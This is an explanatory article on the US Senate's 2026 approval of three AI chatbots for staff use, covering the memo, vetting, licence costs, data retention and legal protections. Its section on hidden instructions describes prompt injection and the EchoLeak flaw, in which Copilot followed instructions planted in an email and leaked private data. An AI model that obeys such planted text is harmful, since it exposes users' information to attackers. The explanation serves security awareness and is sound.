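# The US Senate's approval of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official use

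## What did the Senate approve in March 2026, and who decided?

In a one-page memo on Monday, March 9, 2026, the chief information officer in the office of the US Senate Sergeant at Arms gave Senate staff permission to use three AI chatbots in their official work: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Sergeant at Arms is an elected officer whose department runs the Senate's security, computers and support services. The New York Times broke the news the next day in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. 404 Media then published the memo's full text in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, and FedScoop based *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* on a copy that its reporter had obtained separately.

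In March 2026 the Senate cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for use with Senate data, meaning information that Senate offices create or hold in their official work. In 2023 it had allowed staff to use ChatGPT and the Google and Microsoft chatbots of the day, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop.

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. These three run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to generate new text. A prompt is the request a user types, together with any files the user attaches. A model can produce fluent sentences that are false, and when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, this is called a hallucination. Congressional staff have found that the tools occasionally invent bills, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of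 Congress with little oversight* (2026).

The March approval covered only chatbots, not agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, such as searching files or sending email. The Sergeant at Arms, Jennifer Hemingway, gave senators the example of a system that books plane tickets (*Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, 2026). Six months later, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices still had no authorization for the more advanced tools at the center of the public debate about AI safety.

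### The memo, clause by clause

The CIO opened with the approval itself, which covers three "platforms" for use "with Senate data", and then set different terms for each.

Copilot Chat was available immediately to every Senate employee at no cost. It is included in Microsoft 365, the subscription package with Word and Excel that the Senate already uses. Staff can open it in a web browser or a phone app, and some will see it in a sidebar beside the document they are working on.

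Staff may use the other two products, Google Workspace with Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise (the version OpenAI sells to organizations), only with a license assigned by the Senate. The approval therefore doesn't cover an aide's private ChatGPT account, though headlines about the Senate approving "ChatGPT" tend to omit this. The SAA promised each employee one free license, for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise, so an aide can have Copilot and one of the other two tools at no charge. The CIO did not specify whether the employee or the employing office would choose, or whether an office could pay for the third tool from its own budget.

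Licensing details were due within thirty days, by April 8. On April 22, Hemingway told the Senate appropriations subcommittee responsible for her department's funding that the SAA was offering the licenses to each Senate user.

Most of the remaining text concerns Copilot. The CIO recommended it for "routine Senate work" and listed what that meant: drafting and editing documents, summarizing information, preparing talking points and briefing material, and doing research and analysis. This list appears under a heading about Copilot Chat in the text that 404 Media published, and the CIO offered no equivalent for Gemini or ChatGPT, though press accounts sometimes treat it as the list of approved uses for all three chatbots. It reads more as a description of what Copilot is good for than as a limit on its use, and nothing in the memo forbids aides to use Copilot for other tasks.

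The CIO also gave assurances about data, mainly that Copilot can access only what a user puts into a prompt and that this material stays in Microsoft's government cloud. The CIO then pointed to a Copilot training course.

The memo lists the approved products but includes almost nothing about what staff must not do with them. In a single sentence near the end, the CIO referred staff to the Senate AI Policy, which dates from October 2025 and which the Senate has not published, and to any policy their own office has adopted. For further information, the CIO directed staff to a page on Webster, the Senate's internal website.

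### The Sergeant at Arms and the chief information officer

The first Congress created the post of Doorkeeper in 1789, mainly because the Senate had trouble keeping a majority of its members in the building long enough to do business, according to the U.S. Senate's *Office of the Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper*. The Senate added "Sergeant at Arms" to the title in 1798. The holder still has ceremonial duties, such as escorting visiting heads of state and keeping the Senate's gavel, and can compel absent senators to attend during certain quorum calls.

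The same officer is the Senate's chief of law enforcement and manages most of its support services, including printing, telephones and computers. The office has the largest staff and budget in the Senate. Hemingway asked for $400.6 million for fiscal year 2027 and 44 more positions, which would bring the authorized total to 1,094.

Senators elect the Sergeant at Arms by resolution, usually by unanimous consent, to serve until the Senate elects a successor. They elected Hemingway on January 3, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper* (2025) explains that the Committee on Rules and Administration oversees the office. The Appropriations Committee also helps define its duties.

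The CIO position is much newer. Sergeant at Arms Bill Pickle created it in 2003 and gave it to J. Greg Hanson, a computer scientist who had been chief software engineer for the Air Force, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s CIO* (2003). Hanson held the rank of assistant Sergeant at Arms. The CIO's office now builds and runs the Senate's networks, help desks, web hosting and information security, so it routinely handles questions about whether software is safe for Senate data.

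The public evidence suggests that the Senate's administrators made the decision, acting under their own policy and answerable to two committees of senators. The memo was issued in the name of the CIO's office, and the three outlets that reported on it in March did not name the CIO. In April, Hemingway took responsibility for the decision, telling senators that "we approved three generative AI platforms" with the support of the AI Governance Board, an internal body that the SAA set up alongside the October 2025 policy. Hemingway did not explain what that support involved or whether the board could have refused.

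### Why each office sets its own rules

Senate aides do many kinds of work, and chatbots suit some kinds better than others. Legislative correspondents research and draft replies to letters from constituents. Press secretaries write speeches and deal with reporters. Caseworkers help constituents who are having trouble with a federal agency, such as over a benefit application, and routinely handle personal details. Legislative directors manage a senator's bills and policy positions, counsels advise on the law, and committee staff prepare hearings and investigate. These are only typical duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2012) warns that job titles mean different things in different offices.

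The SAA promised a license to every employee, but nobody outside the Senate knows exactly how many there are. The Senate Employment Office gives a round figure of 5,000 people across 100 senators' offices and 24 committee offices. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, found no authoritative public count, so they counted names in the Senate's telephone directory. They found 6,019 for 2022, of whom 4,162 worked for individual senators and 1,194 for committees. About 40 percent of the senators' own staff worked in the senators' home states. The true total is probably higher, because the directory lists only 467 people under all the Senate's officers and officials together, while the SAA alone had about 1,050 authorized positions in 2026. The difference in dates is too small to explain that gap.

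About 135 separate entities within the Senate can hire their own staff, by the Congressional Research Service's count, so these people do not share an employer in the ordinary sense. Each senator decides how his or her office operates, within the chamber's rules and the law. Since 1948 the Senate has given each member a lump sum for staff and let the member organize the office, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Committee & Office Staff*. Committee chairs have similar latitude over their aides.

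The CIO's authority roughly ends at deciding which software may receive Senate data. Each senator decides whether, for example, a legislative correspondent in their office may draft letters with it. The technology staff seem content with that division. In a piece published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a trainer from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that teaches congressional staff to use AI, explained that the IT departments avoid giving offices detailed instructions because they think each member should judge how far their own aides may go with AI. The trainer complained that this leaves staff with little instruction from anyone.

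Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her aides use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches, The Washington Post reported in August 2026. The newspaper could not establish how many congressional offices have a written policy. Aides in different offices with the same license from the SAA may be working under different instructions, or none.

### What the memo was not

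The Senate did not vote on the approval. The memo is an administrative notice, much like one announcing a new email system, and does not represent the Senate's position on AI or the three companies. The CIO made the tools available without requiring anyone to use them and deferred to office policies, so senators can still keep chatbots out of their offices.

The text that 404 Media published as the full memo contains no warning against entering classified or sensitive information, and the word "classified" does not appear in it. RedState's *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff but Anthropic’s Claude Is Nowhere* nonetheless reported that the memo gives offices such a warning. The company AI CERTs went further on its blog, attributing to the memo a list of prohibitions on classified text, personally identifiable information and building security details, which is also absent from the published text.

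The error likely came from mistaking details in a New York Times article for the contents of the memo. Citing POPVOX's review of the separate, unpublished Senate policy, the article noted that the policy advises users not to enter personally identifiable information or physical security information. Those are two of the three items on the AI CERTs list. The article also raised classified information as an open question.

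Nothing in the memo relaxes the strict protocols that committee aides with security clearances already follow for classified documents. The harder cases involve material that is confidential or politically delicate but not classified. The CIO cleared the tools for "Senate data" but did not define the term in the memo. An aide who wanted to know whether a whistleblower's letter counts would have to check the Senate policy or ask the office.

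The New York Times asked the SAA whether it had given committees more specific guidance and got no immediate reply. The paper also contacted both parties' staff on the Senate Intelligence Committee, where the question about secret material matters most. The Republicans' spokesperson did not immediately respond, and the Democrats' spokesperson declined to comment, citing security. FedScoop asked the SAA how it had approved the three tools and how it was buying them, and got no response. It also asked OpenAI, Google and Microsoft about the approvals and the usage agreements. OpenAI and Google did not answer, and Microsoft declined to comment.

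## How does a tool get approved, and what does the Senate pay?

The Senate's chief information officer (CIO) first ruled on chatbots in December 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate's top tech official greenlights research use of generative AI* (2023). The CIO assessed the risks of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Microsoft's Bing AI Chat (now part of Copilot), and gave staff the results in a notice, the Senate Sergeant at Arms' *Conversational AI Services Available for Research and Evaluation*. The CIO rated all three as having "a moderate level of risk if controls are followed". The controls were precautions that users had to take to make up for weaknesses in the products, and the CIO told staff to read them before using the chatbots.

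Staff could use the chatbots only for research and evaluation, and only with non-sensitive data. Nextgov/FCW described these as two permitted uses, which makes the guidance sound looser than it was, because an aide had to meet both conditions. For example, summarizing a public bill for a senator's actual briefing would have involved only non-sensitive data, but arguably wouldn't have counted as research and evaluation.

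The CIO also told staff to expect no more privacy or accuracy from a chatbot than from a search engine or any other public website. They were to assume that other people might see anything they typed, keep private information out, check every answer against a trusted source, and have a person review whatever the chatbot wrote. The CIO warned that a series of prompts can reveal something even when no single prompt does. For example, an aide who asks ten harmless questions about one obscure tariff could reveal what the senator is working on.

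At this stage, offices that wanted ChatGPT Plus, the paid version for individuals, had to buy it with their own official funds, although OpenAI had temporarily stopped selling subscriptions. The SAA had a limited number of free Plus licenses for members of its AI working group.

The POPVOX Foundation welcomed the notice. Aubrey Wilson, its director of government innovation, commended the Senate for analyzing the risks of several tools and argued that senators and aides would now get direct experience with a technology they were writing policy about. Wilson has since become a prominent critic of how little the Senate discloses about its approvals.

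### Two tiers and a board

In October 2025 the SAA replaced this ad hoc approach with a Senate-wide AI policy and set up the AI Governance Board. Hemingway described the board's job to senators in April 2026 as "structured oversight, strategic direction, and risk management", but did not say who sits on it, how often it meets or whether it votes on individual products.

The policy sorts tools into tiers by the data they may receive. Wilson told FedScoop that Tier 1 tools may receive only non-sensitive Senate data, while Tier 2 tools may receive official Senate data. A senator's published speech could presumably go into a Tier 1 tool, but an unreleased draft would need a Tier 2 tool. The exact boundary is in the policy, which has not been published.

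Copilot Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise were the first tools to reach Tier 2, about five months after the policy came out. A government shutdown took up part of that time. Many legislative branch activities had to stop on October 1, 2025, and the funding law did not pass until November 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). It is unknown whether this delayed the reviews.

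The public account of the tiers comes mostly from POPVOX, which reads the chambers' internal documents and summarizes them. Hemingway confirmed the policy and the board in written testimony but did not mention tiers. Hemingway did describe the three tools as approved "for use with Senate data", which fits Wilson's account, and there is no particular reason to doubt that account. Still, outsiders cannot check the summary against the text, and summaries tend to omit exceptions and definitions.

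### What is known of the vetting

Hemingway's cybersecurity team assesses each tool's risks, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). If the team still works as it did in 2023, it gives each tool a risk rating and lists precautions for users. Under the 2025 policy, someone must also assign each tool to a tier. The Governance Board gives its support at some point, the CIO announces the result, and the SAA assigns licenses where a product needs them. Each senator then decides whether aides may use the tool.

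That sequence does not explain what a product must do to be approved. The closest thing to a published standard is the CIO's assurance to staff in the March memo that Copilot Chat "meets federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements". The CIO did not name the requirements, and the assurance covers only Copilot.

It is also unclear whether the SAA assesses only security or also tests the quality of the answers. A secure chatbot can still describe a bill that doesn't exist. In 2023 the CIO told staff to check the answers for accuracy themselves, which suggests that the assessments were mainly about protecting data. That may have changed under the new policy.

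The SAA also has not explained what happens when an approved product changes. AI companies regularly replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping the product's name, so the ChatGPT Enterprise that an aide opens in December may behave quite differently from the one the SAA assessed before March. Fully reviewing each new model would be slow, but without further review the original assessment would gradually go out of date. Many organizations would settle for a lighter check of each new model.

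Wilson complained to FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or "what it takes to be approved". Wilson argued that this makes it hard to hold the chambers accountable or to compare them with the executive branch, where agencies disclose much of how they govern AI.

Officials have said little in reply, and Hemingway did not address the secrecy in the April testimony. Risk assessments describe products' weaknesses, so publishing them could help an attacker. That is a poor reason to withhold the list of approved tools, since Hemingway named all three in public testimony. Security may justify withholding some of the general criteria, but the Senate could probably publish a good deal about them without exposing a flaw in any particular product.

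Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, urged House appropriators to have the House's technology office post its requirements, its procurement guidelines and the steps for submitting a product. Wilson also testified that House authorizations often take more than a year and that some applicants never get a formal answer. No comparable figures exist for the Senate. The five months it took to approve ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot is a weak guide to how a small company would fare, because all three are among the best-known chatbots in the world and the SAA had already assessed their predecessors.

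Senate aides, unlike the public, can read the policy and the approvals on the internal network. Even so, Keeping Pace, a POPVOX newsletter for congressional staff, refers readers who want their institution's official guidance to either the SAA's portal or POPVOX's own online tracker. That tracker, run by a private nonprofit, is the closest thing to an official list for people outside the Senate.

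### Forty reviews and a model of the Senate's own

The SAA expects to approve more tools. Hemingway told senators in April that more than 40 reviews of other AI tools for possible use with Senate data were in progress, but did not name the products. In August, The Washington Post reported that the Senate had cleared the same three chatbots and that more tools were under review. The SAA publishes no list of approved tools, so it could have approved a minor product in the meantime without outsiders noticing.

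Forty reviews is a large number for an office that had cleared three tools, but it is hard to interpret because a review of a small transcription program and a review of a system that reads a senator's whole mailbox would each count as one. Hemingway also planned to evaluate AI features that vendors have added to software the Senate already uses, as well as agents, in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The added features may be harder to keep up with, because they can arrive in a routine update to a program that the SAA approved years ago for another purpose.

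The approved chatbots run in the cloud, on computers outside the Senate that staff reach over the internet. Hemingway also proposed evaluating "on-site" models, which would let offices use AI without the cloud, and asked for money to hire a data scientist to lead development of such a system for the Senate.

If the model runs on the Senate's own machines, prompts need never reach an AI company, and the Senate decides when the model changes. But the Senate would have to buy and maintain the hardware, and would probably have to settle for a less capable model than the best commercial ones. One data scientist could plausibly install and adapt a model that somebody else had trained, but could not build a rival to ChatGPT from scratch. Hemingway's testimony includes no separate sum for the hardware, so in April the project looked more like an exploration than a planned replacement for the three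 chatbots.

The SAA has also restarted its AI working group, which is open to all Senate staff and meets online to discuss what offices need and what has gone wrong. Hemingway counted more than 300 members from 78 Senate offices. That is roughly one in twenty Senate employees, but well over half of the Senate's 124 member and committee offices, if Hemingway was counting offices of that kind. The SAA can learn from the group which tools aides want, but Hemingway did not describe it as having any say over approvals.

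### The price of a license

"At no cost", in both the memo and the testimony, means at no cost to the employee or the office. The Senate pays for Copilot Chat through its existing Microsoft 365 contract. The SAA buys the Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise licenses centrally, which reverses the 2023 arrangement. Hemingway justified the change by saying it frees offices' own funds for other needs as technology gets more expensive.

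For fiscal 2027 Hemingway asked for an extra $2.8 million to "fund AI licenses for Senate users beyond FY 2026". This is less than one percent of the SAA's total request, but about an eighth of the requested increase over the year before. Of the technology increases itemized in the testimony, only a new data center in the western United States would cost more, at $5.8 million. The same request includes 44 new positions at about $106,000 each, so the AI licenses would cost about as much as 26 of them.

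Hemingway gave no price per license, so the best available estimate is the total annual cost divided by the number of Senate staff. That comes to $560 per person per year using the Senate Employment Office's round number of 5,000 employees, or $465 using the 6,019 names in the 2022 telephone directory. Adding the SAA staff missing from the directory could bring the headcount closer to 7,000 and lower the cost to $400 per person per year, or about $33 a month.

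All three results assume that the SAA budgeted for one license per person. It may have budgeted for fewer, since some aides will be content with Copilot and some senators don't want their staff using chatbots at all. If the SAA expected only half of the 7,000 users to take up the offer, the same $2.8 million would come to $800 per license. The results also assume that Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise cost the same, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

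Public prices offer only a rough comparison. In June 2023 the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (2023) gave the price of ChatGPT Plus as $20 a month, or $240 a year. At that rate $2.8 million would buy more than 11,600 annual subscriptions, far more than the Senate has staff. But that price is old, and Plus is a subscription for individuals, whereas the Senate is buying a version for organizations. Assuming 7,000 users, the budget per user is somewhat less than twice the 2023 consumer price, which looks neither extravagant nor like a bargain.

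Several AI developers have sold federal agencies a year of access for $1 or less through OneGov, a purchasing program run by the General Services Administration, FedScoop reported. The companies presumably hope the agencies will later pay full price. FedScoop could not tell from the March memo whether Congress gets similar terms.

Even at a dollar per person, a year of access for 7,000 people would cost $7,000. Hemingway asked for 400 times as much, so the SAA evidently did not expect to pay OneGov prices in fiscal 2027. It may never have had access to them, or it may have received a cheap first year and budgeted for the normal price afterward, which would fit Hemingway's wording about licenses "beyond FY 2026". Hemingway's testimony did not identify the money that covered the licenses in fiscal 2026, so either explanation is possible.

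If the Senate took a nearly free first year, canceling the two products later would be awkward, because staff would have come to rely on them before anyone had to justify the full price. The Senate has less reason to stay with either company if it has paid ordinary prices from the start.

### Delivery, funding and a new majority

The SAA seems to have met its April 8 deadline for licensing details, or come close, since the licenses were available when Hemingway testified two weeks later. Roll Call reported on April 28 that Senate staff could choose among the three products. Hemingway did not say when the first licenses went out or how many people had one, and many aides may therefore still have been waiting for theirs in April.

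Fiscal 2027 funding took longer. On May 20, the House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the Legislative Branch bill, which funds Congress and its support agencies. The bill left out the Senate's own items, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so it did not affect the licenses. The Senate Appropriations Committee could not agree on overall spending levels and did not take up any of its twelve bills, according to Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. Before the midterm elections, Congress passed a stopgap law to keep the government open until December 11.

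A stopgap generally continues the previous year's funding, with exceptions for particular programs. The SAA therefore started the new fiscal year without the full-year increase it had requested. It could still have kept the licenses, using its general expense budget or contracts signed earlier. Hemingway had requested $236 million for expenses, and a budget that size can usually cover a few hundred thousand dollars a month.

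On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft of its own Legislative Branch bill. Heller's account of it focuses on the Capitol Police and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and does not mention AI licenses. Senate Democrats objected that the draft would provide too little money for the legislative branch, particularly for its oversight of the executive.

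Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a more generous bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced it on December 8, with full-year funding for the legislative branch. Nehls (2026) calculated in *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* that it would raise legislative branch spending by 15 percent over fiscal 2026. The account that funds senators' staff and office expenses would grow from $645 million to $814 million. Both chambers still had to pass the measure when the committee announced it, so the request for AI licenses had not yet become law.

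Passage alone might not reveal much about the licenses. Congress tends to fund offices like the SAA in large lump sums, and $2.8 million is small enough to be included in one without being listed separately. Any instruction about AI would more likely appear in the explanatory statement, a companion document in which appropriators explain how they want the money spent. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (Cole, 2026) scheduled that statement for publication in the Congressional Record on or about December 9. The larger office accounts could matter more in practice, because a senator could use the extra money to hire another aide or to pay for any AI tools that the SAA approves next but decides not to cover.

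Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027 and may elect a new Sergeant at Arms. New majorities have usually picked their own candidate, and Hemingway took office as Republicans took over the chamber. Hemingway stays unless senators elect someone else, and in early December it was unclear what the Democrats would do.

A new Sergeant at Arms would inherit the AI policy, the Governance Board and the unfinished reviews. Because the SAA created all of these by administrative decision, the successor could probably publish or rewrite the approval criteria without a Senate vote. The Committee on Rules and Administration will also have a Democratic chair and could press for either.

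## What happens to the text that staff type in?

When an aide pastes a draft briefing for a hearing into one of the three approved chatbots and asks for a summary, the chatbot sends the whole draft to a data center that Microsoft, OpenAI or Google uses, because the models are too large to run on a laptop. The company's contract with the Senate and the settings that Senate administrators choose determine who can read the draft there and how long the company keeps a copy.

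The CIO's assurances about data cover only Copilot Chat. In the memo text that 404 Media published, the CIO promises that "the same controls that safeguard other Senate data" protect whatever staff share with it. The Senate has not published its agreement with any of the three companies, so their general documentation for business and government customers is the best public guide, although the Senate may have negotiated stricter terms.

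### Copilot Chat

The draft first goes to a program that Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* calls the orchestrator, which coordinates the later steps and screens for harmful content. If web search is on, Copilot may then search for relevant pages with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A language model writes the summary, and Copilot saves it along with the draft before showing it to the aide. Everything except the web search happens within Microsoft 365.

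The saved copy goes into Exchange, Microsoft's email system, where the customer's administrators can search it during an audit or a lawsuit. If the aide uploads the briefing as a file instead of pasting the text, a copy also goes into the aide's account on OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. The customer decides how long to keep chats, and the SAA has not said publicly what period it chose.

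Microsoft tells users that administrators can view their prompts, the answers and any searches that Copilot ran. At the Senate, these administrators presumably work for the SAA. It is unclear whether a senator's chief of staff could ask them for an aide's chats.

Microsoft acts as a data processor, meaning it handles the text only on the customer's behalf. It does not use the text to train the underlying models. If it did, a future model might reproduce phrases from the text for a stranger.

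Copilot sends data outside only when it searches the web. It writes a query of a few words and passes it to Bing. In an example from Microsoft, a user uploads a document on clean energy strategy and asks whether a company called Fabrikam has announced something similar. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements", taking the words "clean energy policy" from the document, but does not send the document itself. A query from a Senate office could include the name of a company that a committee is about to investigate.

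Microsoft removes anything that identifies the user or the organization from the queries Copilot sends to Bing, and its contract terms prohibit using the queries for advertising or for training models. But Bing runs outside the Microsoft 365 boundary, the usual data protection addendum does not cover the queries, and Copilot may send a very short prompt to Bing in full.

Microsoft sells more than one government cloud, and the CIO did not specify which one the Senate uses. In the Government Community Cloud (GCC), which serves federal, state, local and tribal bodies, web search is off unless an administrator turns it on, according to Microsoft. Copilot Chat users cannot turn it on or off themselves. When search is on, they can see the exact search queries for 24 hours in the main chat window, but not in the Word sidebar.

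The SAA has not said which setting it chose, and neither quite fits the memo. With search off, Copilot cannot look up a bill introduced yesterday, which limits the "research" that the CIO recommended it for. With search on, those few words are an exception to the assurance that shared data stays in the government cloud.

Microsoft also sells a fuller product with a similar name, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft told government customers that in GCC this product can draw on everything the user has permission to open in Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's system for shared files). If an aide asked what the committee's counsel had decided about a witness list, Microsoft 365 Copilot could look for the answer in the aide's email, while Copilot Chat could answer only if the aide pasted in the relevant message.

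There are a few exceptions. Copilot Chat can use an internal web page open in Microsoft's Edge browser if a certain setting is on. An agent can also bring in the contents of shared files that an organization has connected it to, but Microsoft (2025) left agents out when it introduced Copilot Chat to GCC that June.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

If the aide uses ChatGPT Enterprise instead, the draft goes to OpenAI. The company encrypts it in transit and in storage, and does not train its models on business customers' data unless they opt in, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Eligible customers can have their data stored in the United States, and can separately require the model to run there. The Senate has not said whether it chose either option.

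According to OpenAI's training material, ChatGPT Enterprise keeps chats in the user's account until the user deletes them, but a customer can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. If the SAA kept the default, a briefing that an aide summarized in April would still be in the aide's account in December unless the aide deleted it.

The customer can also import records of its staff's chats into its own compliance software through the Compliance API. At OpenAI, only a small group of authorized employees can open conversations, and only for specific reasons. That description comes from a machine-generated summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, so the contract may be more precise.

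OpenAI runs a separate edition of ChatGPT Enterprise for customers who need FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes tighter access restrictions and fewer features than the standard edition, with the same rules on training and retention. Its web search is "offline", so ChatGPT consults pages that OpenAI has already collected and does not contact live websites. The results may be out of date, and OpenAI advises users to check current information separately.

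The CIO approved "ChatGPT Enterprise" without specifying whether this meant the ordinary edition or the FedRAMP one. A customer cannot convert an ordinary workspace into a FedRAMP workspace, so OpenAI has to create a new one and move the users and their conversations to it. If the Senate began with the ordinary edition, its staff will stay on it until somebody arranges the move.

### Gemini

The memo calls the Google product "Google Workspace with Gemini Chat", which doesn't clearly match Google's own terms. Google distinguishes the Gemini app, a standalone chatbot, from the Gemini features in Workspace programs such as Gmail and Docs. It also offers Gemini in Chat, a feature of its messaging program. The CIO probably meant the app, perhaps along with the Workspace features, and the difference affects how long the aide's draft is kept.

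In the Gemini app, administrators decide whether to save conversations and can have saved ones deleted after 3, 18 (the default) or 36 months, according to Google. If they turn history off, Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. When staff use Gemini inside a Workspace program, Google keeps the prompt and the answer only until the session ends.

Google's documentation is not entirely consistent on this last point. In separate answers for businesses, Google says that Workspace with Gemini "stores any prompts or generated content alongside your Workspace content". This may refer to text that a user inserts into a document, which stays there. An administrator who needs certainty would have to ask Google.

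Google does not train its models on the draft or let its employees review it without permission. An aide can give some of that permission when rating a bad summary in a Workspace program, by ticking a box on the feedback form that sends Google the prompt and the answer. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months, and uses it to fix problems but not to train the models behind these services.

Gemini can search the user's Gmail and Google Drive, which makes it more like the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot than Copilot Chat. This may make little difference to Senate staff at first, since the Senate runs on Microsoft 365 and an aide's Google account could be nearly empty. It would matter more as aides started to store work there. Administrators can turn the connection off.

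Gemini can also search Google. In the Workspace side panel, the user can choose to retry an answer with a search, while the Gemini app can search as part of answering. Google promises the same privacy commitments for what it sends to its search engine as for other Workspace data. Microsoft promises less for Bing, but explains in much more detail which words it sends there.

### Federal security authorizations

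FedRAMP sorts cloud services into levels, mainly Low, Moderate and High, according to how much damage a breach could do. Reviewers examine safeguards such as encryption, access controls and monitoring, not whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Executive agencies generally need FedRAMP authorization for the cloud services they use. The Senate is not an executive agency and can set its own requirements, but FedRAMP is the closest thing to a common standard for the three products.

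*Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app* (Rison and Hin, 2025) announced FedRAMP High authorization, the highest level, for both forms of Gemini in March 2025, a year before the Senate's approval. To be covered, a customer must buy one of certain Workspace editions and configure it as Google instructs. Google's privacy documentation, last updated in January 2026, excludes NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about a set of documents, and Gemini in the Chrome browser. An aide could easily move from a covered Google product to an uncovered one without noticing, unless the SAA has turned the uncovered ones off.

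OpenAI has Moderate authorization, obtained through FedRAMP 20x, a newer and faster process. The FedRAMP marketplace dates the certification to January 9, 2026, two months before the memo, but OpenAI (2026) did not announce it until April 27, seven weeks after the memo. The reason for the gap is unclear. The authorization applies only to the separate FedRAMP edition, so it covers the Senate's chats only if the Senate uses that edition.

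The public claims about Copilot Chat are strong but less exact. Microsoft advertises GCC as "aligned to FedRAMP High", and the CIO assured staff that Copilot Chat meets federal requirements. "Aligned to" could mean that GCC holds a FedRAMP High authorization or only that Microsoft built it to that standard. The phrase also describes the whole cloud, not Copilot Chat in particular.

### Hidden instructions and software faults

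Attacks and bugs can still cause problems even if a company keeps every promise about data. A language model receives the aide's request and the attached document as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the aide's instructions from instructions that somebody else planted in the document. Security researchers call an attack on this weakness prompt injection. For example, a lobbyist could send a PDF with an instruction for any chatbot to leave out the objections to a bill, written in white text on a white page so that the aide who uploads it doesn't see it.

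In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a serious flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with the employee's files, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the flaw could expose emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft told the magazine that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers.

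EchoLeak relied on Copilot automatically retrieving the attacker's email. Copilot Chat cannot search a mailbox, so the attack would not have worked on it in that form. An aide could still paste or upload malicious text, but the attacker could then reach only what was in that conversation and, with web search off, would have few ways to get it out. Such text seems more likely to distort a summary than to cause a leak.

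Gemini is more exposed to an attack like EchoLeak if it has access to the user's mail. Google says Gemini checks for threats before it performs an action, then excludes malicious content or blocks the action. Google does not say how often those checks fail. The danger grows when an AI system can also act on what it reads, which is one reason to be cautious about agents.

A bug in early 2026 exposed a different weakness, with no attacker involved. Organizations can label an email confidential and set Copilot to skip it, but ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot processed labeled messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. The fault dated from at least January 21. Microsoft issued an alert on February 3, which went largely unnoticed until BleepingComputer reported it, according to The Stack. Microsoft later told customers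 it believed it had fully fixed the fault.

Microsoft stressed that nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. That is a fair point, since the users had written the messages themselves. But an organization may have good reasons for telling Copilot to skip certain messages, such as keeping their contents out of a summary that the user forwards to somebody else.

Microsoft's statement called the affected product "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat", which was also its name for the limited chatbot that the Senate approved. But the bug was in the "work tab", which belongs to the fuller product and can read mail, so it should not have affected the Senate's Copilot Chat. Still, the two products share an orchestrator, so keeping Copilot Chat out of a user's mailbox depends on software working as intended.

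### Who can demand the chats

The public cannot get the chats under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers executive agencies but not Congress. But if an aide sends a letter drafted by a chatbot to an executive agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, somebody could request the agency's copy, though the prompt would remain with the Senate.

Prosecutors and private litigants can demand documents by subpoena, and prosecutors can also seek a search warrant. A senator's main defense is the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about what they say in either chamber. Courts have read the clause to protect other legislative work too, including committee reports and votes.

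The Supreme Court extended that protection to aides in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). Senator Mike Gravel had read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and a grand jury wanted to question one of his aides. The Court held that the clause protects an aide's work if the same work would be a protected legislative act when done by the senator. But it refused to protect Gravel's arrangements for a private publisher to print the papers, because private publication was not part of the legislative process.

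By that test, a briefing for a hearing would probably be protected, and so would the prompt asking a chatbot to summarize it. A press release probably would not be, since the Supreme Court has treated press releases and newsletters as outside the clause. Casework also has a weak claim to protection. An aide who uses one chatbot for all of this work will have the chats in the same account, and a court might have to sort them one by one. No published ruling appears to have applied the clause to a chatbot's records.

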